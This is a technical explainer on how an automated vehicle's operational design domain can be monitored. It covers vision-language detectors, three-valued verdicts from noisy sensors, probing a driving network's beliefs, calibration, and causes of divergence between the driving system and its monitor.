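Building a separate detector for every attribute is expensive, and developers have to add more detectors whenever the ODD changes. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models as a general alternative. These models take an image and a written instruction and answer in text. The researchers used them without training them for the task, so a developer could add an attribute by editing the instruction.

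Their dataset, ODD-TAX-232, has ten images for each of 232 concepts. The concepts are 96 scenery elements, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 "trigger conditions", such as a sign that has become hard to read. Each image has one label, for its main concept. The score is recall, the share of images for which the model named that concept.

Ünal and colleagues first compared nine prompting methods on GPT-4o. A prompt with a plain list of all concepts gave a recall of 0.40. Splitting the list among five "expert" prompts, each covering a category such as weather or signs, raised recall to 0.59. Recall reached 0.73 when each expert prompt also required step-by-step reasoning. The weather prompt, for instance, told the model to look for visible precipitation, identify its type and then judge its intensity. This method used about 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of instructions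 for every image and submitted the image five times, which would be slow and costly on a moving vehicle.

Some additions lowered recall. Asking the model to identify the road type first, and then only the concepts that belong on that type of road, cut recall to 0.22. Asking it to review its own answers cut recall to 0.36. Ünal and colleagues attribute these results to early mistakes that carried through to later steps.

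They then ran the best method on four models.

| Recall by category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Trigger conditions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| All concepts | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

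Molmo-72B performed poorly on the number of lanes, damaged surfaces and bad weather, and Llama 4 Maverick on rare markings and small defects. Llama led on weather, but the 12 weather concepts had only 120 images in total, so its advantage over GPT-4o was about six images.

All four models scored higher on Mapillary Vistas, a street-scene dataset with fewer and more familiar categories. Gemini found 97.7% of the objects there, but only 71% of its detections were correct. GPT-4o found 92.2%, and 82% of its detections were correct. Ünal and colleagues preferred GPT-4o for this task because a wrong detection could make a vehicle stop unnecessarily in dense traffic. ODD-TAX-232 cannot be used to measure such errors because each image has only one label, so a model's other answers cannot be checked.

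They conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to serve alone as an on-board ODD sensor, but that the model could be useful for checking a route in advance, where people can catch its mistakes. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But even a model that labelled every image correctly might not show whether the robotaxi was inside its ODD, because the rain classes are too coarse. The weather prompt distinguishes only light, moderate and heavy precipitation, and the robotaxi's limit falls inside the British specification's heavy class.

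### From a noisy reading to a verdict

Suppose that the robotaxi's cameras give a visibility of 170 metres. Their error is unbiased, meaning that it averages zero, and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 metres. The limit of 150 metres is one standard deviation below the reading, so the chance that the true visibility is below the limit is

P(*d* < 150) = Φ((150 − 170) / 20) = Φ(−1) ≈ 16%

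where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. A direct comparison of 170 with 150 would return "inside" and hide a risk of about one in six.

The developers might instead require 95% confidence that visibility is within the limit. The reading then has to exceed the limit by 1.645 standard deviations:

150 + 1.645 × 20 ≈ 183 metres

By the same reasoning, the monitor can classify the vehicle as outside its ODD with 95% confidence only when the reading is below about 117 metres. For any reading between the two thresholds, the vehicle's status is undetermined.

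| Reading | Likely range (reading ± 33 m) | Verdict on visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 167–233 m | Inside |
| 170 m | 137–203 m | Undetermined |
| 130 m | 97–163 m | Undetermined |
| 110 m | 77–143 m | Outside |

Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), give the general principle behind three-valued verdicts. A monitor returns "true" if the property holds in every case that fits the observations, "false" if it holds in none, and "?" otherwise. The visibility rule is a statistical version of this principle, since it disregards unlikely cases.

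Requiring the extra confidence means that the monitor more often fails to confirm that the robotaxi is inside its ODD when it is. If the true visibility is a steady 170 metres, the robotaxi is inside its ODD, but the monitor can confirm this only about 26% of the time, when the reading reaches 183 metres.

Better measurement narrows the undetermined band. Averaging four readings with independent errors halves the standard deviation to 10 metres and lowers the required reading to about 166 metres. However, four images taken a fraction of a second apart through the same dirty lens probably share much of their error. Averaging also doesn't reduce bias. If the cameras consistently read 20 metres too high, a single reading of 183 metres leaves a 26% chance that visibility is below the limit, rather than 5%.

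The calculation also assumes that, before the reading, all visibilities near the limit were equally likely. The chance that the true visibility is below 150 metres would be lower than 16% on a road where fog is rare, and higher in a valley known for fog.

A combined verdict on several uncertain conditions is less certain than the verdict on any one of them. If rainfall, visibility and standing water each have a 95% chance of being within their limits, and their errors are independent, there is about an 86% chance that all three are. For a 95% chance overall, each condition would need a chance of about 98.3%, which raises the required visibility reading to about 192 metres.

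A monitor cannot determine some conditions, however long it runs. Bollig describes a system in which an error has no effect that the observer can see, so no monitor could detect it. In another of his examples, the error always becomes detectable eventually, but the delay has no upper limit. Black ice could resemble either case. The monitor cannot detect it if no sensor responds to it, and will detect it too late if the only sign is a skid.

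### What can be proved about unreliable observations

Besides normal error, noise includes messages that go missing, arrive twice, arrive in the wrong order or contain a wrong value. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic called EDMon for working out what a monitor can still conclude when any of these message faults occur. The paper's results are certain rather than probabilistic, provided that the faults stay within a stated bound.

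Ferguson and colleagues prove that if at most *l* readings are corrupted, a monitor that receives *k* + *l* sightings of an event can conclude that the sensor sent at least *k*. They also prove that no less demanding test works. For example, suppose that a camera sends frames labelled "water" or "no water", and that the link may corrupt up to two of the labels. If the monitor receives three "water" labels, at least one must be genuine, but if it receives only two, both could be errors.

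The rule for ruling out water is less helpful. If the monitor receives no "water" labels, the camera may still have sent up to two, because the link could have changed both to "no water". The absence of "water" labels therefore does not prove that the road was dry, but the robotaxi needs evidence that water is absent before it can confirm that it is inside its ODD.

The counting rule has a practical advantage because it is an ordinary formula about events over time, a kind that existing monitoring tools can handle. These tools, including RTLola, which the German Aerospace Center used for its drone, cannot run formulas written in EDMon.

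Ferguson and colleagues also examine when a verdict is *trustworthy*, meaning that the monitor would have reached the same verdict on the data as originally sent. Some verdicts remain trustworthy even when messages are lost. For example, if a road-closure message arrives, the operator must have sent one, even if other messages were lost, but if none arrives, the operator may have sent one that was lost.

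If no corruption of the data could ever change a monitor's verdict, the monitor would have to return the same verdict for every possible input, which would make it useless. Any useful monitor therefore has to assume some limit on how many readings are wrong.

That assumption is hard to justify for the robotaxi's cameras. Suppose the true visibility is 170 metres and the monitor takes ten readings with independent errors, each with a 16% chance of falling below 150 metres. The chance that more than three do so is about 6%, so a proof that allows for three wrong readings would rest on an assumption that fails that often. The theorems also take the sensor's output as given. If a camera labels deep water as wet tarmac in every frame, the monitor will be wrong even if the link delivers every label perfectly.

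Two channels together can provide stronger guarantees than one. Suppose one channel may swap two neighbouring messages and the other may corrupt a single message. If both deliver the sequence "open, one lane closed, closed", Ferguson and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the first two messages are correct and in the right order, which neither channel could guarantee alone. The proof relies on the channels failing in different ways, and it would not cover a fault that affected both.

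### Comparing on-board and off-board sources

On-board sensors measure conditions at the vehicle's location with little delay and without a data link. However, CEDR (2022) lists conditions that a vehicle cannot detect directly, including planned roadworks, black ice, and fog or a blocked lane beyond its line of sight. Off-board data is often the only source of information about these conditions.

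A dirty lens on the vehicle does not affect off-board sources, but these sources can miss local conditions. In *Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Driving*, CEDR notes that even advanced motorway control systems have monitoring points 500 to 1,000 metres apart. A 300-metre fog bank could lie between two of these points, and both would miss it.

CEDR's proposed quality targets show what an automated vehicle would need from such a service. Data should be available 99.9% of the time, weather reports should be accurate to within 100 metres, and transfer from the station to the server should take less than 10 milliseconds. Information should reach the national access point, a public data service, in under a minute. CEDR expects that only vehicles reporting from the road can provide the 100-metre accuracy. Its recommendations are for around 2035, when enough vehicles may be reporting.

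At motorway speed, the robotaxi covers about 1.7 kilometres in a minute, so if a notice arrives even one minute late, the robotaxi could already be well into a closed section. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is also unavailable for about nine hours a year. If the robotaxi has no other source for the road's status, that condition is undetermined during those hours, and some of the outages may well come during storms.

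Developers have doubts about relying on data from the infrastructure. CEDR asked them to rate the importance of each attribute, and most of the eight responses broadly agreed with its own high ratings. One respondent rated more than 90% of the attributes as low priority, which CEDR suggests may reflect a concern raised in its workshop that developers cannot always trust this data. The developer also remains responsible if outside information contributes to a crash.

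The feedback suggests two uses for data from outside the vehicle. Within sensor range, the data can serve as a second check on what the vehicle measures. Beyond that range, they can extend the area in which the vehicle may operate, but only if the developer is convinced that they are reliable. The data must be far more reliable for the second use, because the vehicle cannot check them against its own measurements until it gets closer. If a report puts visibility two kilometres ahead at 400 metres, the robotaxi can plan to continue, but it still has to measure the visibility when it arrives.

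## Finding out what the driving system believes

To detect a missed exit from the ODD, a monitor needs both good estimates of conditions such as rainfall and visibility and access to the system belief. The ADS derives this belief from its own estimates, and the software may not store it in any one place.

### Four places to look

In scene B above, a cloudburst has just ended and water lies across the lane. Suppose the robotaxi approaches at 90 km/h and has not recognised the water. A monitor could look in four places for the robotaxi's belief about the lane.

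| Place | Possible reading in scene B | Belief it suggests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated attribute values | Rainfall 1 mm/h, visibility 900 m, no water | All six conditions hold | The planner may use other data |
| Flag that permits automated mode | "Permitted" | The vehicle is inside its ODD | The flag may depend on only some of the conditions |
| Confidence attached to perception | 0.93 for "wet tarmac" | The dark patch is probably not standing water | The score may not match how often the network is right |
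| Plan | Hold 90 km/h for the next 200 m | The lane ahead is clear | Different beliefs can lead to the same plan |

Here all four readings support the same wrong conclusion, but they can also conflict. If the flag depends on a one-minute average, the ADS may estimate rainfall at 14 mm/h while the flag still permits automated driving. A monitor can detect that conflict without an outside sensor, but the conflict alone doesn't show whether the estimate or the flag is wrong.

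*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023), a theoretical study of what such systems need to observe and know, allows for conflicting beliefs. Several components may determine a belief together, and the design may not ensure that the result is rational. The system might classify an object as a house at one moment and as a tree at the next.

The flag and the plan matter most for detecting a missed exit, because they show whether the vehicle will keep driving. The estimates and confidence scores help engineers find out why. All four readings need timestamps, since a flag recorded half a second later may apply to a different stretch of road.

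### When one network replaces the modules

Some driving systems use a single neural network, rather than separate perception and planning modules, to turn camera images into a path. The network may have no variable for rainfall or standing water. A monitor can still read the planned path, and the mode flag if separate software sets it, but it has no list of estimated values to read.

Engineers can try to recover the missing values with a probe. They record the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on drives where they know the rainfall. They then fit a simple function that predicts the rainfall from those numbers:

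estimated rainfall = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

where each *h* is an activation and the fit determines each *a* and *b*. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that limiting probes to simple functions avoids trivial results. A complicated function might work out the rainfall for itself from whatever image data the activations still carried, and its success would reveal little about the network.

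Probes recovered the state of the board from a network trained to play Othello, in a study cited by *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). That paper applies linear probes throughout vision-language models, not only to particular components. An earlier study compared two designs for one such component and found that neither preserved fine spatial detail, which a vehicle would need to tell water in its own lane from water in the next. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes a driving network in traffic with several vehicles, reading both the network's own plan and its predictions about the vehicles around it.

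A successful probe shows only that the information is present, because a network may encode rainfall without using it to set the speed. Engineers can test whether the network uses it by altering the activations so that the probe's estimate rises from 2 to 12 mm/h, then checking whether the planned speed falls. If the plan never changes, the probe has probably found information that does not affect the driving.

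A probe is itself a trained component, so it may fail in weather that its training data did not include. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves neural detectors of unfamiliar inputs out of its method because each would need its own training and assurance, and even its own ODD. A probe also does not supply a limit. Dario and colleagues note that the boundaries of an ODD do not always match the boundaries of the data that matter to a learned component. Nothing in the network necessarily changes at 10 mm/h, so the monitor has to apply that limit to the probe's estimate.

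### Belief as a set of possible worlds

Rakow defines a belief as the set of worlds that the system currently considers possible, where a world is a description of the situation, including its past and how it might develop. The system believes a statement when the statement is true in every world in the set. This definition does not depend on where the software stores the belief.

Suppose that the robotaxi's camera shows a dark patch 100 metres ahead, which could be wet tarmac, a shadow or standing water.

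| Worlds in the set | Believes "no water"? | Believes "water"? |
|---|---|---|
| Wet tarmac, shadow, standing water | No | No |
| Wet tarmac, shadow | Yes | No |
| Standing water | No | Yes |

In the first row, the ADS is undecided. If the next camera frame leads it to discard the standing-water world, it moves to the second row and believes that the lane is free of water. If there is water in the lane, this belief is false because the ADS discarded the only world that matched the road.

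In Rakow's model, a belief depends on the history of observations and on a knowledge base, which holds rules from engineers and messages from trusted sources. Given a rule such as "motorways drain within ten minutes of the rain stopping", the system would discard the standing-water world even if the camera showed nothing new. Rakow calls such entries "believed knowledge" because the system treats them as true although they may be false. Including them in the model lets engineers find rules that are too coarse.

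The designers also decide which worlds the software can represent. If none of these worlds contains standing water, then "no water across the lane" is true in all of them, whatever the camera shows. An ADS that cannot represent standing water therefore always believes that there is none.

Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) therefore uses doxastic logic, the logic of belief, rather than the logic of knowledge, to represent false beliefs and their revision. An ODD monitor needs both ideas, because the ADS's beliefs may be false and the monitor has to work out what it can know about them.

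### What a plan reveals about a belief

*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) adds an account of how a system acts on its beliefs. In its example, a car called *ego* has the goal of turning left across the path of an oncoming car. *Ego* can turn safely if the other car is fast and has already passed, but must drive straight on if the other car is slow. It can observe the other car's colour but not whether the car is fast or slow, and its knowledge base contains the rule that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow.

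In the first version, *ego*'s colour sensor swaps red and blue at a distance but works correctly close up. *Ego* starts with a false belief about the other car, but this does no harm because *ego* corrects it one step later, before it has to decide whether to turn.

In the second version, the sensor always swaps the colours. An engineer could still program *ego* to turn whenever it believes that the other car is slow. Since that belief is always wrong, *ego* would turn at the right times and never crash, even though its simulation predicted a collision on every turn. Anyone who inferred *ego*'s belief from its plan would therefore conclude the opposite of what it believes.

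Rakow excludes such a design from the class of "autonomous-decisive" systems. A system in that class always takes an action that its simulation rates best in every world it considers possible. It must also do no worse than a strategy that uses its observations directly. If different actions are best in two possible worlds, a system may have no such action, and then it cannot decide based on its beliefs. Rakow proves that, for a finite model, an algorithm can determine whether an autonomous-decisive system is possible with given sensors and goals, so engineers could use this check early in a design.

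The robotaxi's plan is therefore good evidence of a belief only if the planner uses that belief. A plan to hold 90 km/h may mean only that the planner does not use the water estimate. Even if the planner does use it, the evidence is partial, because a plan to slow to 60 km/h could follow from a belief about water or about traffic.

### The two properties as formulas

Let *I* stand for the robotaxi's six-condition formula, Bel(*I*) for "the ADS believes *I*", and □ for "at every moment of the trip". The two properties to monitor are:

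1. □ *I*
2. □ (Bel(*I*) ↔ *I*)

The first property means that all six conditions hold throughout the trip. The second means that, throughout the trip, the ADS believes it is inside its ODD exactly when it is. A missed exit violates the second property because Bel(*I*) is true while *I* is false, and a false exit violates it because Bel(*I*) is false while *I* is true. An undecided ADS does not believe *I*, so it counts as treating itself as outside, in line with the cautious rule for unknown values. If a cloudburst takes the robotaxi outside its ODD and the ADS recognises this, the first property fails and the vehicle needs a fallback, but the second property still holds because the ADS has made no mistake.

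Rakow's formulas describe only the content of a belief, so they can express Bel(*I*) but cannot compare it with the real *I*. The monitor has to get evidence about the real conditions from another source.

### What a monitor can know from partial observations

Bollig's three-valued verdicts also define knowledge, in that an observer knows a statement when it holds in every run that fits the observations. A monitor can therefore refute the first property during a trip but cannot confirm it, because the vehicle may still leave the operational design domain. A verdict of "false" is permanent, so if rain causes an exit at nine o'clock, "all conditions held throughout the trip" stays false after the rain stops. That verdict suits a trip record, but controlling the vehicle requires a new verdict on *I* at each moment.

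The second property is harder, as two drives show. In one drive, water lies across the lane and the ADS fails to recognise it. In the other, the lane is only wet. The monitor receives the same data in both drives: a rainfall of 1 mm/h, a visibility of 900 metres, an estimate of "no water" and a flag set to "permitted". It therefore cannot detect the missed exit in the first drive.

Bollig turns this comparison into a test. Let *m* stand for a missed exit, Bel(*I*) ∧ ¬*I*. The developers want a guarantee that the monitor will know of any missed exit within *D* time steps:

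□ (*m* → *D* steps later, the monitor knows that *m* has occurred)

The guarantee fails exactly when two drives can produce the same observations until *D* steps after a missed exit in one of them, and the other has had no missed exit by then. Bollig shows that software can efficiently search a finite model for such a pair. If it finds one, the developers need another source of observations or a longer deadline. A roadside camera that reported the water within five seconds would distinguish the two drives above.

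Bollig proves that a monitor can detect every fault within *D* steps if and only if, on a faultless run, it can always confirm that no fault had occurred up to *D* steps earlier. With a five-second delay, the robotaxi's monitor can therefore confirm only that there was no fault up to five seconds ago, and at 90 km/h the vehicle has travelled 125 metres since then.

These guarantees depend on the model. Bollig's logic assumes that the model contains the real run, so whatever an observer knows is true. If the developers' model has no run in which the roadside camera misses water, the monitor may "know" that the lane is clear and be wrong. Bollig also notes that adding knowledge to a logic with real-valued timestamps quickly makes questions undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer all of them. Counting time in fixed steps, as in the test above, avoids this.

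### Checking perception against a second sensor

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor that compares two lists of nearby objects. One neural network produces a list from camera data, and another produces a list from lidar data. Each list gives every object's class, height, width, distance, time of detection and confidence score. The safety requirement is that at least two different sensor sources consistently detect the objects in a region around the vehicle.

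A component called Safe Zone calculates that region from values such as speed and steering angle. A second component, the AI Perception Validator, discards objects outside the region and looks for pairs whose attributes differ by less than thresholds taken from a hazard analysis. Because the sensors run at different rates, the validator allows time for a match when an object appears in only one list. If no match appears within a set time limit, it reports an inconsistency. With a limit of half a second, the robotaxi would travel about 14 metres at 100 km/h before the alert.

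The researchers tested the monitor in a laboratory on a stationary 1:8 model car.

| Scene | Detected by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden dummy outside the region | Lidar only | Consistent |
| Wooden dummy inside the region | Lidar only | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the region | Both | Consistent |

All three results were correct under the monitor's rules, which shows that the logic works. But three scenes without movement can't show how often the monitor would miss errors or raise false alarms in traffic. Aslam and colleagues leave moving objects and the vehicle's response to an alert for later work.

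The two lists may also be less independent than they look. Neither network estimated distance, so the researchers calculated it from the lidar's measurements. If they did this for both lists, agreement on distance adds little evidence.

The validator counts two empty lists as consistent. That is reasonable on an empty road, but it also means the monitor raises no alert when both networks miss the same object. Standing water could easily be such a case for the robotaxi, since cameras and lidar can both miss it. The check shows only that the two networks' outputs agree. When a condition requires something to be absent, that agreement is weak evidence of its absence unless at least one sensor would reliably have detected it.

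### A model of the vehicle's own abilities

The ADS needs information about what its sensors can detect to judge how reliable an empty list is. Nolte and colleagues, in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, call a vehicle's internal models of its own properties its self-representation. These models cover the vehicle's shape, how it moves, how its hardware and software fit together, and how well each of its abilities is working. Self-perception is the process of updating them. The self-representation does not include the ODD, because the ODD governs the whole design and is not a property of the vehicle's present state.

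The self-representation limits what the vehicle may do. Nolte and colleagues take the actions that the surroundings permit and the actions that the vehicle's own abilities permit, and allow only those in both sets:

*A*(admissible) = *A*(surroundings) ∩ *A*(abilities)

In their example, two automated vehicles want to drive straight across a junction. One cannot detect anything behind it. It may cross, but it should not brake hard, because another vehicle might be following closely. The other cannot detect anything to its left, so it cannot see one arm of the junction. Its only admissible action is to stop.

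The same idea applies to the robotaxi's belief about water. Suppose its self-representation records a detection range of 45 metres for dark surfaces, like that of the research car's lidar. An empty reading then does not let the ADS rule out water 60 metres ahead, so at 90 km/h it cannot properly believe that its stopping distance is free of water. An ADS without a model of its range might conclude from the same reading that there is no water ahead.

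The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its example assumes that both vehicles have recorded their blind spots correctly, which is the difficult part. A self-representation is itself a belief and can be out of date, for instance if dirt has cut the 45 metres to 20. As one remedy, Nolte and colleagues mention a proposal by Koopman and colleagues that vehicles occasionally test their remaining capabilities with manoeuvres. A short, gentle braking test could check the tyres' grip, but the robotaxi has no equally simple test for its ability to detect water.

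### What a confidence score is worth

The network in scene B labelled a patch "wet tarmac" with a confidence of 0.93. It computed that score from the same image and learned weights as the label, so whatever produces a wrong label can also produce a high score. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (Kannan and Salado, 2025) describes engineering tests as a way to build degrees of justified belief, seldom certainty. The score does not justify believing that the patch is wet tarmac until someone has compared many of the network's scores with what was really on the road.

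Calibration compares a network's confidence scores with how often it is right. A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are correct. Suppose engineers collect 1,000 frames with a score of 0.95 and find that the label was right in 900. They can add a correction that turns 0.95 into 0.90. Developers can then choose a threshold based on how often they need the label to be right.

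The visibility limit in the previous section shows why this is useful. The required reading of 183 metres was based on an assumed standard deviation of 20 metres. If comparison with a roadside visibility meter shows that the standard deviation is actually 30 metres, a reading of 183 metres leaves a risk of about 14%, not 5%, that visibility is below the limit. Restoring the intended 95% confidence would require a reading of about 199 metres.

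Calibration does not improve the individual labels. After the correction, the network is still wrong in 100 of the 1,000 frames, and the score does not show which ones. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can be useless. If water appears in 2% of frames, a detector that always reports "no water" with a confidence of 0.98 is right 98% of the time, which matches its confidence, but it never detects water.

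An average can also hide errors in the conditions that matter most. If a system labels 10,000 frames "no water", each with a score of 0.98, and 9,800 of the labels are correct, the score matches the overall accuracy even if all 200 errors occur in those conditions.

| Conditions | Frames | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 9,700 | 9,690 | 99.9% |
| Just after a cloudburst | 300 | 110 | 37% |
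| All frames | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

The score is well calibrated overall, but after a cloudburst the label is wrong more than half the time. Engineers could calibrate the score separately for frames taken after a cloudburst and for all other frames, if they have enough of each and the vehicle can tell which group it is in, for example from a record of recent rainfall. They cannot do this for conditions they have never recorded, and a developer is likely to have the fewest recordings from outside the ODD, where the system can fail to detect that the vehicle has left it.

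Another gap is that an object detector scores only the objects it reports, so if it misses the water entirely, there may be no score to calibrate.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) relies on an object detector's past performance instead of its current score. The method learns from a training dataset the conditions in which the detector works reliably, and expresses them as rules that people can read. A monitor then checks those conditions while the vehicle drives. An engineer can inspect a rule and check how many examples support it, which isn't possible with only a score of 0.93. However, the rules describe only conditions that occurred in the dataset, and the monitor has to measure those conditions correctly to apply them.

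## Comparing the two and explaining why they differ

A monitor can compare its own estimate of the conditions with its reading of the system belief. Comparing only the verdicts, "inside" or "outside", would hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the robotaxi's ADS estimates rainfall at 12 mm/h and visibility at 300 metres, while the monitor's independent estimate is 6 mm/h and 120 metres. Both sets of estimates put the vehicle outside its ODD, the ADS's because of rain and the monitor's because of fog. When the ADS's rainfall estimate drops to 8 mm/h, the robotaxi will resume normal driving in fog that the ADS has not recognised.

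### The comparison step by step

The two estimates must describe the same moment and place. Suppose a roadside meter measures a visibility of 120 metres just as the robotaxi passes it at 100 km/h, and the reading arrives 40 seconds later. By then the robotaxi is 1.1 kilometres further on, perhaps in clear air. The monitor should compare the reading with the estimate that the ADS held as it passed the meter, so it needs a short history of those estimates. The comparison shows whether the cameras were reading correctly at that point, although it comes too late to show whether there is fog around the vehicle now.

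The monitor then compares the values attribute by attribute, allowing for measurement error. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

σ(difference) = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The standard deviation is 20 metres for the cameras and 15 metres for the meter, so it is 25 metres for the difference between their readings. If neither source is biased, about 95% of differences are smaller than 49 metres. The size of a difference alone does not determine whether it affects the verdict.

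| ADS estimate | Independent estimate | Difference | Verdicts at the 150 m limit | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 m | 140 m | 70 m | Differ | Possible missed exit |
| 170 m | 140 m | 30 m | Differ | Too close to the limit to tell |
| 500 m | 400 m | 100 m | Agree | No exit, but one source may be faulty |

One comparison in 20 will fall outside the 49-metre band by chance. At ten comparisons a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds, so it should require the difference to persist. Requiring five consecutive differences outside the band would cut the rate to about one false alarm in 90 hours of driving if successive errors were independent, but they rarely are.

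Waiting to see whether a disagreement persists before reporting it also filters out flicker. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that detect an object only sporadically in a short video, even though the images hardly change. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system. It notes that such a filter causes a delay, during which a faster vehicle travels further. The robotaxi's developers could wait ten seconds before reporting a disagreement about rain, but no more than half a second for water across the lane.

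The monitor then labels any persistent difference. If the ADS treats the vehicle as inside its ODD and the independent estimate puts it outside, the monitor records a suspected missed exit. In the reverse case, it records a suspected false exit. If both verdicts agree but the values are too far apart, it records a measurement discrepancy. If either value is missing or too uncertain, it records an unconfirmed comparison. The first two labels include "suspected" because the independent estimate may be the wrong one.

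The log entry should contain both values with their uncertainties, the time and place of each measurement, the mode flag, and the versions of the software and the ODD specification. Raw sensor data are worth keeping too. Werling and colleagues record these data and reference measurements during track tests so that they can run later software versions on the same drives. With such recordings, engineers investigating a mismatch can correct one suspected fault at a time and see whether the mismatch disappears.

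Engineers also need a way to decide which side was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers a monitor that either allows a planned action or intervenes. In its method, engineers decide which response was correct using a rule that they fix in advance and that does not use the monitor's own score. If they judged each case by that score, the monitor would be right by definition. The paper also groups records by operating conditions, such as dry urban driving by day at 10 to 15 metres a second with one software version, because a monitor's record in one group is weak evidence of how well it works in another.

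### Seven causes of divergence

The comparison cannot reveal that an attribute is missing from the specification. The robotaxi's formula has no term for wind or ice, so the ADS and the monitor both return "inside" in a gale on an exposed bridge. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the difference between intended and specified behaviour a semantic gap. Evidence of the gap has to come from other data, such as large steering corrections on that bridge whenever it is windy.

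A wrong threshold is easier to find, because the ADS and the monitor give different results for the same measured value. Some ODD tables give rainfall in centimetres an hour, so a programmer might enter the robotaxi's limit of 10 mm/h as 10 cm/h. The ADS would then accept rain of up to 100 mm/h. At 12 mm/h, both would measure the rain correctly, but only the monitor would report an exit from the ODD. Neither would report it if both read the limit from the same faulty file.

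A blinded sensor often affects the estimates of several attributes at once. For example, water on the camera lens can spoil the estimates of visibility, standing water and road signs. If the software keeps the last good value while the image is unusable, the ADS's visibility estimate may stay at 400 metres while a lidar-based estimate falls to 130 metres. If the camera's estimates recover when the lens washer runs, the problem was probably on the lens.

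Stale data are harder to recognise because an old value can still be plausible. Suppose the control centre closes a road at 21:00. The ADS is using a map it downloaded at 20:50, while the monitor receives the closure over a separate link. Timestamps expose the problem only if they record when a value was true, rather than when the vehicle received it.

Conditions can also change while the software is still processing them. If rainfall jumps from 4 to 20 mm/h and the ADS uses a ten-second average, the average takes 3.75 seconds to pass the 10 mm/h limit, and the robotaxi travels 104 metres in that time at 100 km/h. A monitor that uses unaveraged readings reports a missed exit until the average passes the limit. Whether the ADS actually missed an exit depends on the averaging period in the specification.

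An overconfident model gives a high score to a wrong answer. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the usual confidence score in a classifier assumes a fixed list of classes. A road-surface network with only the classes "dry", "wet" and "snowy" must classify standing water as one of them, and it may output "wet" with a score of 0.95. They add that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data. Overconfidence appears in the log as a high score that repeatedly conflicts with a second sensor's readings.

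Finally, a correct reading may never reach the function that permits automated mode. The perception software recognises the water, but this function uses only rainfall and visibility, so its flag stays at "permitted", and a better water sensor would not change that. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) presents a mathematical model of hazards at junctions in which safety depended mainly on how often the driving policy, including its safety monitors, failed. This held even though the model let the policy fail more often after a perception failure than after a correct detection. The result depends on the chosen failure rates, which made perception failures rare, and might not hold in heavy rain.

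### The vehicle's ODD and the model's training data

Overconfidence often comes from a gap between two descriptions of the operating conditions. Developers define the vehicle's ODD in terms such as rainfall and road type, whereas a neural network learns from pixels or laser points. Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish the distribution of conditions in the ODD from the distribution of sensor data. An ageing camera, for example, changes the sensor data even if the conditions stay the same. The robotaxi may also be driving at night in 9 mm/h of rain, which its ODD permits, and produce images unlike any its vision network was trained on.

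Hodge and colleagues describe the ODD as a region within the set of everything the vehicle might meet, and the model as a smaller region inside the ODD, with holes. Their example is a sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training set may contain too few pictures for the model to learn it. Another sign may be well represented in the training set and still fall into a hole because the training process failed to capture it. A vehicle-level ODD monitor could detect at most the first of these three problems.

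This is why developers add out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs that differ from the training data. Hodge and colleagues describe two main kinds of difference. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not:

*p*(*x*) changes, *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same

Here *x* is the input and *y* is its label. A network trained on daytime images and then run at night faces such a shift. In a semantic shift, the labels change. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters. Many older datasets don't include them, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

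Some detectors are part of the model they check and use its internal features. This saves computation, but the detector's performance then depends on the model's. Others run as a separate algorithm, which can give a more independent result but requires more computation.

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating "out of distribution" as a synonym for "unsafe", because a model may handle an unfamiliar scene well. The opposite error is also possible, because two things can differ greatly in meaning while sharing texture or shape. Hodge and colleagues call this a feature gap. Standing water and wet tarmac could easily be such a pair, so a detector that looks for unusual pixels might accept a flooded lane as an ordinary wet road.

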